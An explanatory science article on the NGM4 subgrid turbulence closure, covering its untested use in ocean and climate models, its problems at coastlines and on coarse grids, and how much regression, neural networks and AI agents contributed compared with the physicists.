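When the paper came out in February 2026, the University of Chicago reported that its researchers were working with other teams to test the equation in simulations of ocean currents. As of early December, nobody appears to have published a simulation with NGM4 in any ocean model, including MOM6, which several American climate models use, and NEMO, which the UK's Earth System Model uses. The closest evidence comes from neural networks and from Zanna and Bolton's 2020 formula, which is almost the same as NGM2.

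### A related formula in an ocean model

Zanna and Bolton had run their formula in a single layer of water, at half strength. In *A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization*, Pavel Perezhogin, Zanna and three co-authors put it into MOM6, which divides the ocean into stacked layers of different density. They applied the formula separately in each layer and made its coefficient proportional to the area of a grid cell, with an adjustable factor γ.

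Their first test ocean had two layers and two wind-driven gyres. They compared runs on a quarter-degree grid with a reference run on a grid of 1/64 of a degree, or about 1.5 kilometres. On stored data, the formula removed energy from small eddies and returned energy to large ones, much as the true unresolved eddies did. In a running simulation, it instead removed energy from the large eddies and added energy to ripples near the grid scale. NGM4's good energy transfer on stored data therefore does not guarantee that it would behave well in an ocean model.

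Perezhogin and his co-authors smoothed the stress to control the ripples. They replaced each value with a weighted average over a 3 × 3 block of points and repeated this four times. A second version also removed the smooth part of the velocity gradients before calculating the stress, which strengthened the backscatter. Both versions needed a separate eddy viscosity to damp the shortest waves. Some simulations remained stable without this viscosity, but the average sea surface was then most accurate with the formula switched off.

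The second test ocean, NeverWorld2, has 15 layers and resembles a simplified Atlantic, with an open channel in the south like the Drake Passage. Without a closure, the quarter-degree model had about a quarter of the kinetic energy of a reference run at 1/32 of a degree. Both smoothed versions roughly tripled the model's kinetic energy. The table gives typical errors in the average depth of layer boundaries, along two north–south lines, and in the average sea surface height. The last row shows results for an existing closure that returns energy through a negative viscosity.

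| Quarter-degree simulation | Layer depths, Drake Passage | Layer depths, mid-ocean ridge | Sea surface height |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backscatter closure | 52.1 m | 40.3 m | 10.1 cm |
| Formula with smoothed stress | 34.5 m | 20.8 m | 9.0 cm |
| Formula with both filters | 26.9 m | 18.4 m | 8.0 cm |
| Negative-viscosity closure | 27.8 m | 20.7 m | 7.1 cm |

The smoothed versions took 4 and 6 per cent of the model's running time, compared with 2.5 per cent for the original formula. They also needed tuning. In the two-gyre ocean, γ values of 1 and 2 worked reasonably well over a range of grids, but in NeverWorld2 the researchers raised both to 2.5 and weakened the formula wherever the currents varied sharply. A modeller who had to smooth NGM4's stress might have to adjust its strength too, even though theory fixes its coefficients.

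### Coastlines

The derivation of NGM4 assumes that filtering a derivative gives the same result as differentiating the filtered field. This is true in the Chicago simulations, where the filter is the same everywhere and the domain has no edges. If the filter width Δ varies from place to place, the two results for a field a differ by about

(ΔΔ′/12) a″,

where Δ′ is the rate at which the width changes with distance. On a quarter-degree grid in open water, Δ′ is less than 0.01 and the error is small. Near a coast the filter has to change shape within about one filter width, so the error can be as large as the terms in the closure.

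At a coast, NGM2 and NGM4 can underestimate the stress by more than half. Suppose that a current running along a straight coast speeds up steadily with distance from land, and that the filter skips the land and rescales its remaining weights. In open water, both models give the exact stress for this current. At the coast, NGM2 gives 36 per cent of the true stress and NGM4 gives 43 per cent, because the lopsided filter flattens the resolved velocity profile. If the filter instead treated the land as motionless water, the true stress itself would be different.

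In *Evaluation of Analytical Turbulence Closures for Quasi-Geostrophic Ocean Flows with Coastal Boundaries*, Suresh Babu, Sadam and Lermusiaux (2025) simulated two-dimensional flow past islands and capes. They represented land with a mask, equal to 1 on land and 0 in water, that brings the fluid to rest on land. Filtering the equations then produces another unknown term, from the product of the mask and the velocity. NGM4 has no counterpart to this term, and a Taylor series cannot represent the mask's jump at the shore. Suresh Babu and colleagues tested only the standard and dynamic versions of Smagorinsky's and Leith's closures, and concluded that coastal flows need new ones. They also cite neural-network closures that produced unphysical patterns near coasts in global ocean models.

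A learned closure can work in a flow with walls. Frezat, Gastine and Fournier (2026), in *Online learning of subgrid-scale models for quasi-geostrophic turbulence in planetary interiors*, simulated rotating flow in a ring-shaped container with rigid walls. They moved the fine data to a coarse grid with a method that keeps the fluid at rest at the walls, then trained a neural network inside the running simulation. After training over one turnover time, the network reproduced the energy spectra and a slow drift of the jets that took about ten turnover times. It also outperformed Leith's closure. NGM4 would need an additional rule to handle walls, whose effect a network can learn from data.

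In MOM6, Perezhogin and his co-authors applied a simple rule to Zanna and Bolton's formula: they set the stress component τ_12 to zero at the coast so that no momentum passes through. NGM4 would also need a rule for its second derivatives, because they require velocities on the far side of the shoreline.

### Derivatives on an ocean model's grid

The Chicago solver represents the flow as a sum of waves, so it can calculate derivatives of any order very accurately. Ocean models usually estimate them from the differences between neighbouring grid values. The simplest estimate of a second derivative is

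a″ ≈ [a(x + h) − 2a(x) + a(x − h)] / h²,

where h is the grid spacing. For a wave eight spacings long, this gives 95 per cent of the true value, and for a wave four spacings long it gives 81 per cent. NGM4's Δ⁴ term multiplies two second derivatives together, so it falls to 90 and 66 per cent of its proper size. More accurate estimates use more distant points, which makes coastlines harder to handle.

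The grid layout causes another problem. MOM6 stores the eastward velocity on the eastern and western sides of each cell and the northward velocity on the northern and southern sides. The stress components τ_11 and τ_22 belong at the centre of the cell, and τ_12 at its corners. NGM2 transfers no energy in two dimensions because the contributions of these components cancel at each point, but the cancellation fails when the components are in different places. Perezhogin and his co-authors found an averaging scheme that restores the cancellation over the whole domain on a simple grid. They used this scheme in the two-gyre ocean, but a scheme without this property was more stable in NeverWorld2.

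An imperfect cancellation could do more harm to NGM4, because an error in the large Δ² term could hide the energy transfer from the much smaller Δ⁴ term.

### Layers that thicken and thin

An ocean layer can thicken in one place and thin in another, so its horizontal flow can have some divergence. The proof that NGM2 transfers no energy then no longer holds. In a few trial runs in NeverWorld2, adding NGM2's divergence terms to Zanna and Bolton's formula made the simulations less stable. Perezhogin and his co-authors also partly blamed numerical failures on layers only around a centimetre thick, which were present in about 40 per cent of the model area.

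A study from June 2026 points the same way on divergence. Zanna and Perezhogin (2026), in *Towards bridging the gap between data-driven and theoretical turbulence closures*, used output from a climate model with a tenth-degree ocean, filtered to a grid of 0.4 degrees. They combined genetic programming with linear regression to search for a formula for the force from unresolved eddies. The most important term for the force in direction i was

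(∂²ū_i/∂x_j∂x_k)(∂ū_j/∂x_k),

summed over j and k, which is the force from NGM2 without its divergence part. In the upper North Atlantic, this term alone matched the true force better than the whole of NGM2. The researchers attribute this to small-scale noise from the divergence.

The search also found a second term, which Zanna and Perezhogin connect with the theory of fluids whose stress is not simply proportional to the strain rate. That theory includes a memory term, which they think could return energy to the large eddies. The search did not find the memory term, and they attribute this to data being saved too infrequently.

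Their study does not mention NGM4 or the 2026 Chicago paper, and they did not run any of the formulas in an ocean model. The search scored each candidate term by its correlation with the force, minus a small penalty for length. Like the scoring in the Chicago group's 2023 search, this gave little advantage to a small term that matters mainly for energy transfer.

In a stratified ocean, large eddies get much of their energy from sloping boundaries between light and heavy water, and they flatten those slopes as they grow. They do this by moving water and heat, which a momentum stress such as NGM4 affects only indirectly. The same Taylor series gives a formula for heat transport, but its Δ² version was unstable in the 2023 convection tests, and the 2026 paper tested the Δ⁴ term only for momentum.

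### Grids too coarse for the equation

In the Chicago tests, NGM4 was stable only on grids that captured more than 80 per cent of the enstrophy. Many ocean models use grids that are much coarser than this relative to the size of their eddies. *A Framework for Hybrid Physics-AI Coupled Ocean Models* (2025) describes a global version of MOM6 with 75 layers and a quarter-degree grid, which captures only some of the large eddies, mostly at low latitudes. Climate models often use even coarser ocean grids.

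Perezhogin, Adcroft and Zanna (2026) used a half-degree grid in *Calibration of a neural network ocean closure*. In the two-gyre ocean, such a grid captures less than 25 per cent of the eddies' kinetic energy. It must capture an even smaller share of the enstrophy, because enstrophy is concentrated in smaller eddies.

They started with a neural network trained on stored data and adjusted 14 of its parameters to improve the running model. For the two-gyre ocean, they ran 100 simulations with slightly different settings, used the results to estimate which changes would reduce the errors, and repeated this ten times. They aimed to match the average position of the layers, and how much it varied, in a model with a resolution of 1/32 of a degree. The calibrated network reduced the errors by a factor of 1.7 to 3.3 compared with using no such closure, depending on the measure and the test ocean.

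It is also unclear what the 80 per cent condition would mean in a real ocean. Nobody can run a DNS of an ocean to measure its total enstrophy, and the total in a high-resolution ocean model depends on the model's grid and viscosity.

The size of ocean eddies also varies with latitude. In *Evaluating the prediction of subgrid eddy kinetic energy*, Wilder, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) used a simplified Atlantic built with NEMO. In the main southern jet, typical eddies were about 37 kilometres in size, and the quarter-degree grid spacing was 20 kilometres. Farther south, in a high-latitude gyre, they were only about 9 kilometres in size, smaller than the 13-kilometre grid spacing there. A single global grid could therefore suit NGM4 in one region but be far too coarse in another.

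In a study published in November 2026, Wilder and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the surface kinetic energy of unresolved eddies, using ten years of output from a model with 1/16-degree resolution. The inputs were the resolved vorticity, the kinetic energy of the larger motions, and the size of the eddies relative to the grid spacing. The best network, trained on four regions, had an R² of about 0.95 for the average energy and 0.8 to 0.9 for variations around that average. In a northern jet outside its training data, its daily R² ranged from 0.26 to 0.9. A network trained only on the southern jet overestimated the energy in the high-latitude gyre, partly because the relevant eddies there were smaller than the grid spacing.

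They cite the 2026 Chicago paper only as an example of filtering data and moving it to a coarser grid, and they do not test NGM4. But a comparison would be easy. They define the unresolved energy as

½(⟨|u|²⟩ − |ū|²) = ½(τ_11 + τ_22),

so NGM4 already gives a formula for it that needs no training. The network's accuracy would mean more if it beat that formula on the same data.

The two closures would be used differently in a running model. Wilder and colleagues plan to use the energy their network predicts to set how strongly an existing closure flattens the density layers. So far they have tested the network only on stored data, and they have left simulations with NEMO for later work.

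### Clouds and convection

The atmosphere has the same kinds of problem with layers and mountains, and it also has clouds. The Taylor series works because the unresolved stress comes from a product of two smooth velocities, but condensation begins abruptly when air reaches its limit for water vapour. Suppose half of a grid cell has 2 per cent more vapour than the air can hold and the other half has 20 per cent less. The average is 9 per cent below the limit, so a model that uses only the average produces no cloud, although half the cell should be cloudy. A formula based on gradients of the average wind cannot correct this.

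A typical storm cloud is also only a few kilometres across, too small for most climate models to resolve. NGM4 could at best replace one of a model's many closures, and the others would still introduce errors.

### How much a closure changes the climate

*Impact of Data-Driven Eddy Parameterization on Climate State* (Shi, Perezhogin and colleagues, March 2026) shows how much a single ocean closure can affect a simulated climate. The experiment used the smoothed form of Zanna and Bolton's formula in a coupled ocean and atmosphere model of a simplified planet, with one thin strip of land from pole to pole and an open channel in the south. The grid spacing was a quarter of a degree in the ocean and one degree in the atmosphere.

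They ran the model for 40 years with the formula and 40 without it. The formula, which acts only on ocean momentum, raised the ocean's total kinetic energy by about 13 per cent and increased the flow of heat towards the poles, most strongly in the Southern Hemisphere. The middle latitudes cooled and the high latitudes warmed. The atmosphere then carried less heat towards the poles, and its mid-latitude jet moved towards the equator.

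Shi and colleagues could not check whether these changes made the climate more realistic, because their planet has no real counterpart. They also held carbon dioxide at its preindustrial level, so the experiment measures the effect on the average climate, not on projected warming.

There is even less evidence on extremes, where Jakhar and colleagues consider closures an especially large source of uncertainty. Eddy viscosities produced too few intense vortices in the Chicago tests. If they did the same in a climate model, it could underestimate severe storms. Testing whether NGM4 would do better would require running it in a model with clouds, rain and real geography.

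AI weather models can forecast without explicit closures. They learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes over a period of hours, including the effect of unresolved eddies. But *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, June 2026) reported that AI struggled with events that had no precedent in its training data. This favours keeping physical equations for a warmer climate, where unprecedented extremes matter most. The finding is little help in choosing a closure for those equations, since the physics-based models used for forecasting already rely on closures that predate NGM4.

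## What the AI did and what the physicists did

The AI behind the Chicago equation was the relevance vector machine, a regression method from 2001, not a chatbot or a neural network. For 100 snapshots on a grid with 128 points a side, its input is a table with 930 columns and about 1.6 million rows. The calculation doesn't depend on what the columns represent.

Jakhar and colleagues call equation discovery "a class of AI techniques", which is common usage. But the University of Chicago's account also mentions the energy use of popular chatbots, so a reader could easily imagine something like a chatbot, which is a very different kind of system.

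### Who did each step

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the flows, the filter and the grids | The researchers |
| Listing the candidate terms | The researchers |
| Fitting coefficients and discarding uncertain terms | The regression |
| Working out why the 2023 equation failed | The researchers |
| Deciding to judge equations by energy transfer as well | The researchers |
| Picking one equation from those the regression produced | The researchers, using plots of its results |
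| Recognising the Taylor series | The researchers |
| Deriving the equation by hand | The researchers, and others before them |
| Testing it in running simulations | The researchers, with an ordinary flow solver |

The researchers built a lot of physics into the library of candidate terms. They designed it with several symmetries in mind, one of which is that the subgrid stress is the same for an observer who moves past the flow at constant speed. The regression could only combine terms from this library.

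The regression could not have diagnosed the failure of NGM2 either, because by its own measure NGM2 was excellent.

The published papers don't show whether the group first tried the Δ⁴ term because the regression had returned it or because a Taylor series suggested it. Jakhar and colleagues write that the connection with the higher-order series became clear only after the AI-based discovery. But they had known since 2023 that NGM2 was the first term of that series, and when the first term isn't enough, the second is an obvious thing to try. They had tried it by March 2024.

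This division of labour came from the group's choice of tool, not from a limit on what AI can do. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that involved far harder mathematics than the derivation of NGM4.

### Was the AI critical?

Jakhar and colleagues acknowledge that the closure "could have been derived analytically decades ago", but write that AI played a critical role in its discovery. Hassanzadeh told the University of Chicago that AI was accelerating the discovery, not doing all of it.

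The best argument for the stronger claim is that the regression drew attention to a neglected idea. Most researchers had given up on gradient closures before two searches, first Zanna and Bolton's and then the Chicago group's, led back to them. A formula that keeps emerging from data is worth understanding even if it fails, and the Chicago group might never have studied this one without the regression.

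Hassanzadeh said the regression also "gave us confidence that pages and pages of calculations are worth trying". The Taylor series produces many terms at order Δ⁴, including products of first and third derivatives, and it isn't obvious at the start that most of them will cancel. The regression kept only products of matching second derivatives, so a researcher who had seen that result could expect the other terms to cancel.

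Jakhar and colleagues also argue that the search showed NGM4 and NGM6 to be the best representation of both the stress and the energy transfer among 930 candidate terms. The search is good evidence for the claim about the stress. Each component of NGM4 has five terms, and 930 candidates can form nearly 6 trillion five-term formulas, far more than anyone could test by hand. The regression does not test each formula either, so it can miss a good one.

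The evidence is weaker for the energy transfer, because the researchers calculated it only for the formulas that remained after the fit to the stress. The library could have contained a formula that matched the stress slightly less well but the energy transfer better, and it would have been dropped before that calculation. NGM4 falls well short of the true average transfer, so a better formula is possible.

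The main argument against the claim is that the equation already existed. Carati, Winckelmans and Jeanmart published a formula for every coefficient in 2001, and Eyink had written out the second-derivative terms by 2006. Jakhar and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the expansion to higher-order terms "had not been previously pursued", and the preprint's abstract is wrong to state that earlier work found only the second-order expansion. The preprint cites Carati and colleagues only for the poor stress patterns of eddy viscosities, and Eyink only for the failures of gradient closures. Jakhar and colleagues could have found the equation by reading these two works more closely, without any simulation data.

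The terms were therefore not new, but using them in a running simulation appears to have been. This mattered because nobody could determine from theory alone whether the truncated series would blow up. The evidence that two terms are enough is also new, but it covers only four flows on fairly fine grids, and the Georgia Tech group found that NGM4 needed added damping in more demanding conditions.

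That evidence came from ordinary simulations, not the regression. The AI was critical in leading this group to the right experiment, but it wasn't necessary for finding the equation, which had been in print for nearly two decades.

### A blueprint for other sciences?

The Chicago researchers hope their approach could be a blueprint for using AI elsewhere in science. It worked in two-dimensional turbulence under three favourable conditions: they had reliable data, the answer was a short combination of terms in their library, and they knew of a physical quantity that was missing from the fit.

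Few fields have data as good as a DNS, and neuroscience has nothing comparable for a living brain. Strey (2025), in *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations*, applied equation discovery to neuroscience. The method recovered the correct form of the equations for a standard chaotic system and for a real electrical circuit, even when the noise in one measured variable was five times as strong as the signal. Strey then used it on a simulated population of neurons to find equations that predict how the density of connections affects the main frequency of the population's oscillations and how closely the neurons fire together.

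Strey compared these trends with three sets of recordings from inside rat and human brains but did not fit the equations to the recordings, which therefore test the equations only indirectly. Strey also warns that a perfect fit does not guarantee a unique equation, since different formulas can sometimes reproduce the same data. The Chicago group could remove this concern for NGM4 by deriving the equation.

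The second condition, that the library contains a short answer, is hard to check in advance. Jakhar and colleagues listed it in 2023 among the weaknesses of their method, and their search failed when they switched to a sharp spectral filter. The method is most certain to succeed where it is least needed, because a Taylor series already supplies the answer there. A search might be more valuable where no such series exists, as with the abrupt onset of condensation in clouds, but the library may not contain the answer.

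A discovered formula can also be useful without a derivation. *Data-driven Symbolic Closure for Turbulence Modeling in the Lattice Boltzmann Framework* (2026) describes a closure found by symbolic regression, which searches for the form of an expression as well as its coefficients. The closure went into a solver that tracks how populations of fluid particles move and collide on a grid. There, the closure outperformed Smagorinsky's in a channel with walls, although the training data included no such flow. However, nobody has derived its empirical coefficients and fractional exponents from the theory of turbulence. It contains a ratio of rotation to strain, which can become extremely large where the fluid spins without deforming. Users have to find out by testing where such a formula stops working. With NGM4, they can predict from the Taylor series that it loses accuracy near the grid scale.

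The third condition is the part of the Chicago work that other fields could copy most easily. The researchers took a formula with an excellent score and calculated something the score barely measured. Energy transfer was a good choice because theorists had long identified it as important and the existing data were enough to compute it. In a field without such a quantity, researchers would have to guess what a well-fitting formula had failed to capture.

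### An Oxford formula for turbulence near walls

Other work from 2026 splits the tasks between AI and researchers differently. In September, Jianou Jiang and Budimir Rosic published a formula for turbulence close to a smooth wall, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers use machine learning to simplify a longstanding turbulence problem*. Turbulence there gains energy from the main flow (production) and loses it as heat (dissipation). The formula gives the ratio of production to dissipation at each distance from the wall.

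Jiang and Rosic used symbolic regression to automate the search for an expression, and combined it with an analysis of the physics. They fitted the resulting formula's four constants to simulations of flow in a channel, then kept those constants fixed and compared the formula with 19 profiles from four other simulation codes. It closely matched the profiles in the near-wall regions of channels, pipes and boundary layers.

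The ratio of production to dissipation starts below 1 at the wall, rises to about 1.8 and then falls towards 1. Assuming the two are equal therefore overestimates dissipation by about 80 per cent at the peak. The formula reduced the typical error in estimated dissipation by 88 to 95 per cent compared with that assumption. This is a large improvement, but the baseline was weak because researchers had known since at least 1988 that production and dissipation can differ substantially near a wall.

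All of these tests used stored data. The formula has not yet been tested in a complete flow simulation, the kind of test that NGM2 failed.

### An MIT method that keeps predictions bounded

In November, Chandler's *New approach enables physically consistent AI models of chaotic systems* described a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that builds a physical constraint into a neural network. Sunbochen Tang, Navid Azizan and Themistoklis Sapsis developed it to keep learned models of chaotic systems from producing values that grow without limit.

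The method dates from a preprint by Tang, Sapsis and Azizan (2024), in *Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Embedded Dissipativity*. One part of the model is an ordinary neural network that estimates how fast the state x of the system changes. Call this estimate f. Another part is an energy-like function V(x), which increases with distance from a central point, and a threshold c. Training determines f, V and c together. The constraint is that V must always satisfy

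dV/dt ≤ c − V.

Whenever V is above c, it has to fall, and the excess shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). The state therefore always returns towards a bounded region, inside which it can move chaotically. To enforce this, the model replaces f with

f* = f − ∇V · max(0, ∇V·f + V − c) / |∇V|².

If f already satisfies the constraint, the correction is zero. Otherwise, the correction is the smallest change that makes f satisfy it. A very large region would satisfy the constraint without being informative, so the training also penalises the region's volume.

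The researchers imposed only the general principle that the system loses energy when it strays too far. The shape of V comes from the data and need not match any physical energy, so in this respect they supplied less physics than the Chicago group did. But their constraint applies throughout every prediction, whereas the Chicago group used energy transfer only to choose between finished equations.

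Tang and colleagues proved that the predictions remain bounded and tested the method on three small systems, with three, five and eight variables. By comparison, the vorticity on a grid with 128 points a side has 16,384 values. In the five- and eight-variable systems, an unconstrained network blew up within 50,000 time steps, while the constrained one stayed bounded and reproduced the energy spectrum. *ECO* (2025) extends the approach to models that predict whole fields, including flows governed by the Navier–Stokes equations. Neither version produces a short equation that a physicist could derive or inspect.

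### AI agents that propose and test closures

AI took over the most steps in *Gradient-Aware AI Agents for Autonomous Turbulence Model Discovery via Differentiable CFD*, by four researchers at Cornell University. Their agents all used GPT-5-mini, a small language model. One agent proposed a closure, and others wrote the code, checked it, ran the simulation and analysed the result. The first agent took the earlier results into account in its next proposal. The flow solver calculated how the error would change with each parameter, so the agents could train a closure inside a running simulation. Each run consisted of 30 experiments. In two-dimensional flow, a run took 4 to 11 hours without human help.

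People still set the problem by choosing the flow, the grid, the statistic to match and the parts of the model that the agents could change. In the search for a subgrid closure, they required an eddy viscosity, so the agents could not have arrived at NGM4. The agents' success with Smagorinsky's formula is therefore not evidence against gradient closures.

In another task, the Cornell researchers knew the correct answer because they had simulated two-dimensional turbulence with a drag of 0.15 and extra damping of small eddies, set to a strength of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They gave the agents the resulting energy spectrum and a model with half the drag and no extra damping. When limited to explicit formulas, the agents found the correct form of the law and fitted a drag of 0.138 and a damping strength of 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. The error in the spectrum fell from 41.4 to 0.76. In the last experiment of that run, the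 agents added a Smagorinsky eddy viscosity, which the true law does not contain. The error fell to 0.34, but the fitted damping strength moved away from its true value.

The agents also responded to failures. They had to find a formula for the friction at the walls of a three-dimensional channel, and in many early attempts the simulation became unstable or the friction collapsed to zero. They then began to hold the friction near a realistic average and allow only limited corrections, and recorded that this was to prevent a collapse. The best resulting model reduced the error in the average velocity profile from 55.9 to 16.5, although the standard model remained more accurate in part of the channel. Nobody had told the agents to use this structure, so they had done some of the diagnosis that the physicists did in Chicago.

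The proposals started mostly from well-known closures and never from more recent or specialised ones. The Cornell researchers suggest that a more capable language model and access to the literature could improve the proposals. Access to the literature would also have helped the Chicago group, because their equation had already been published.
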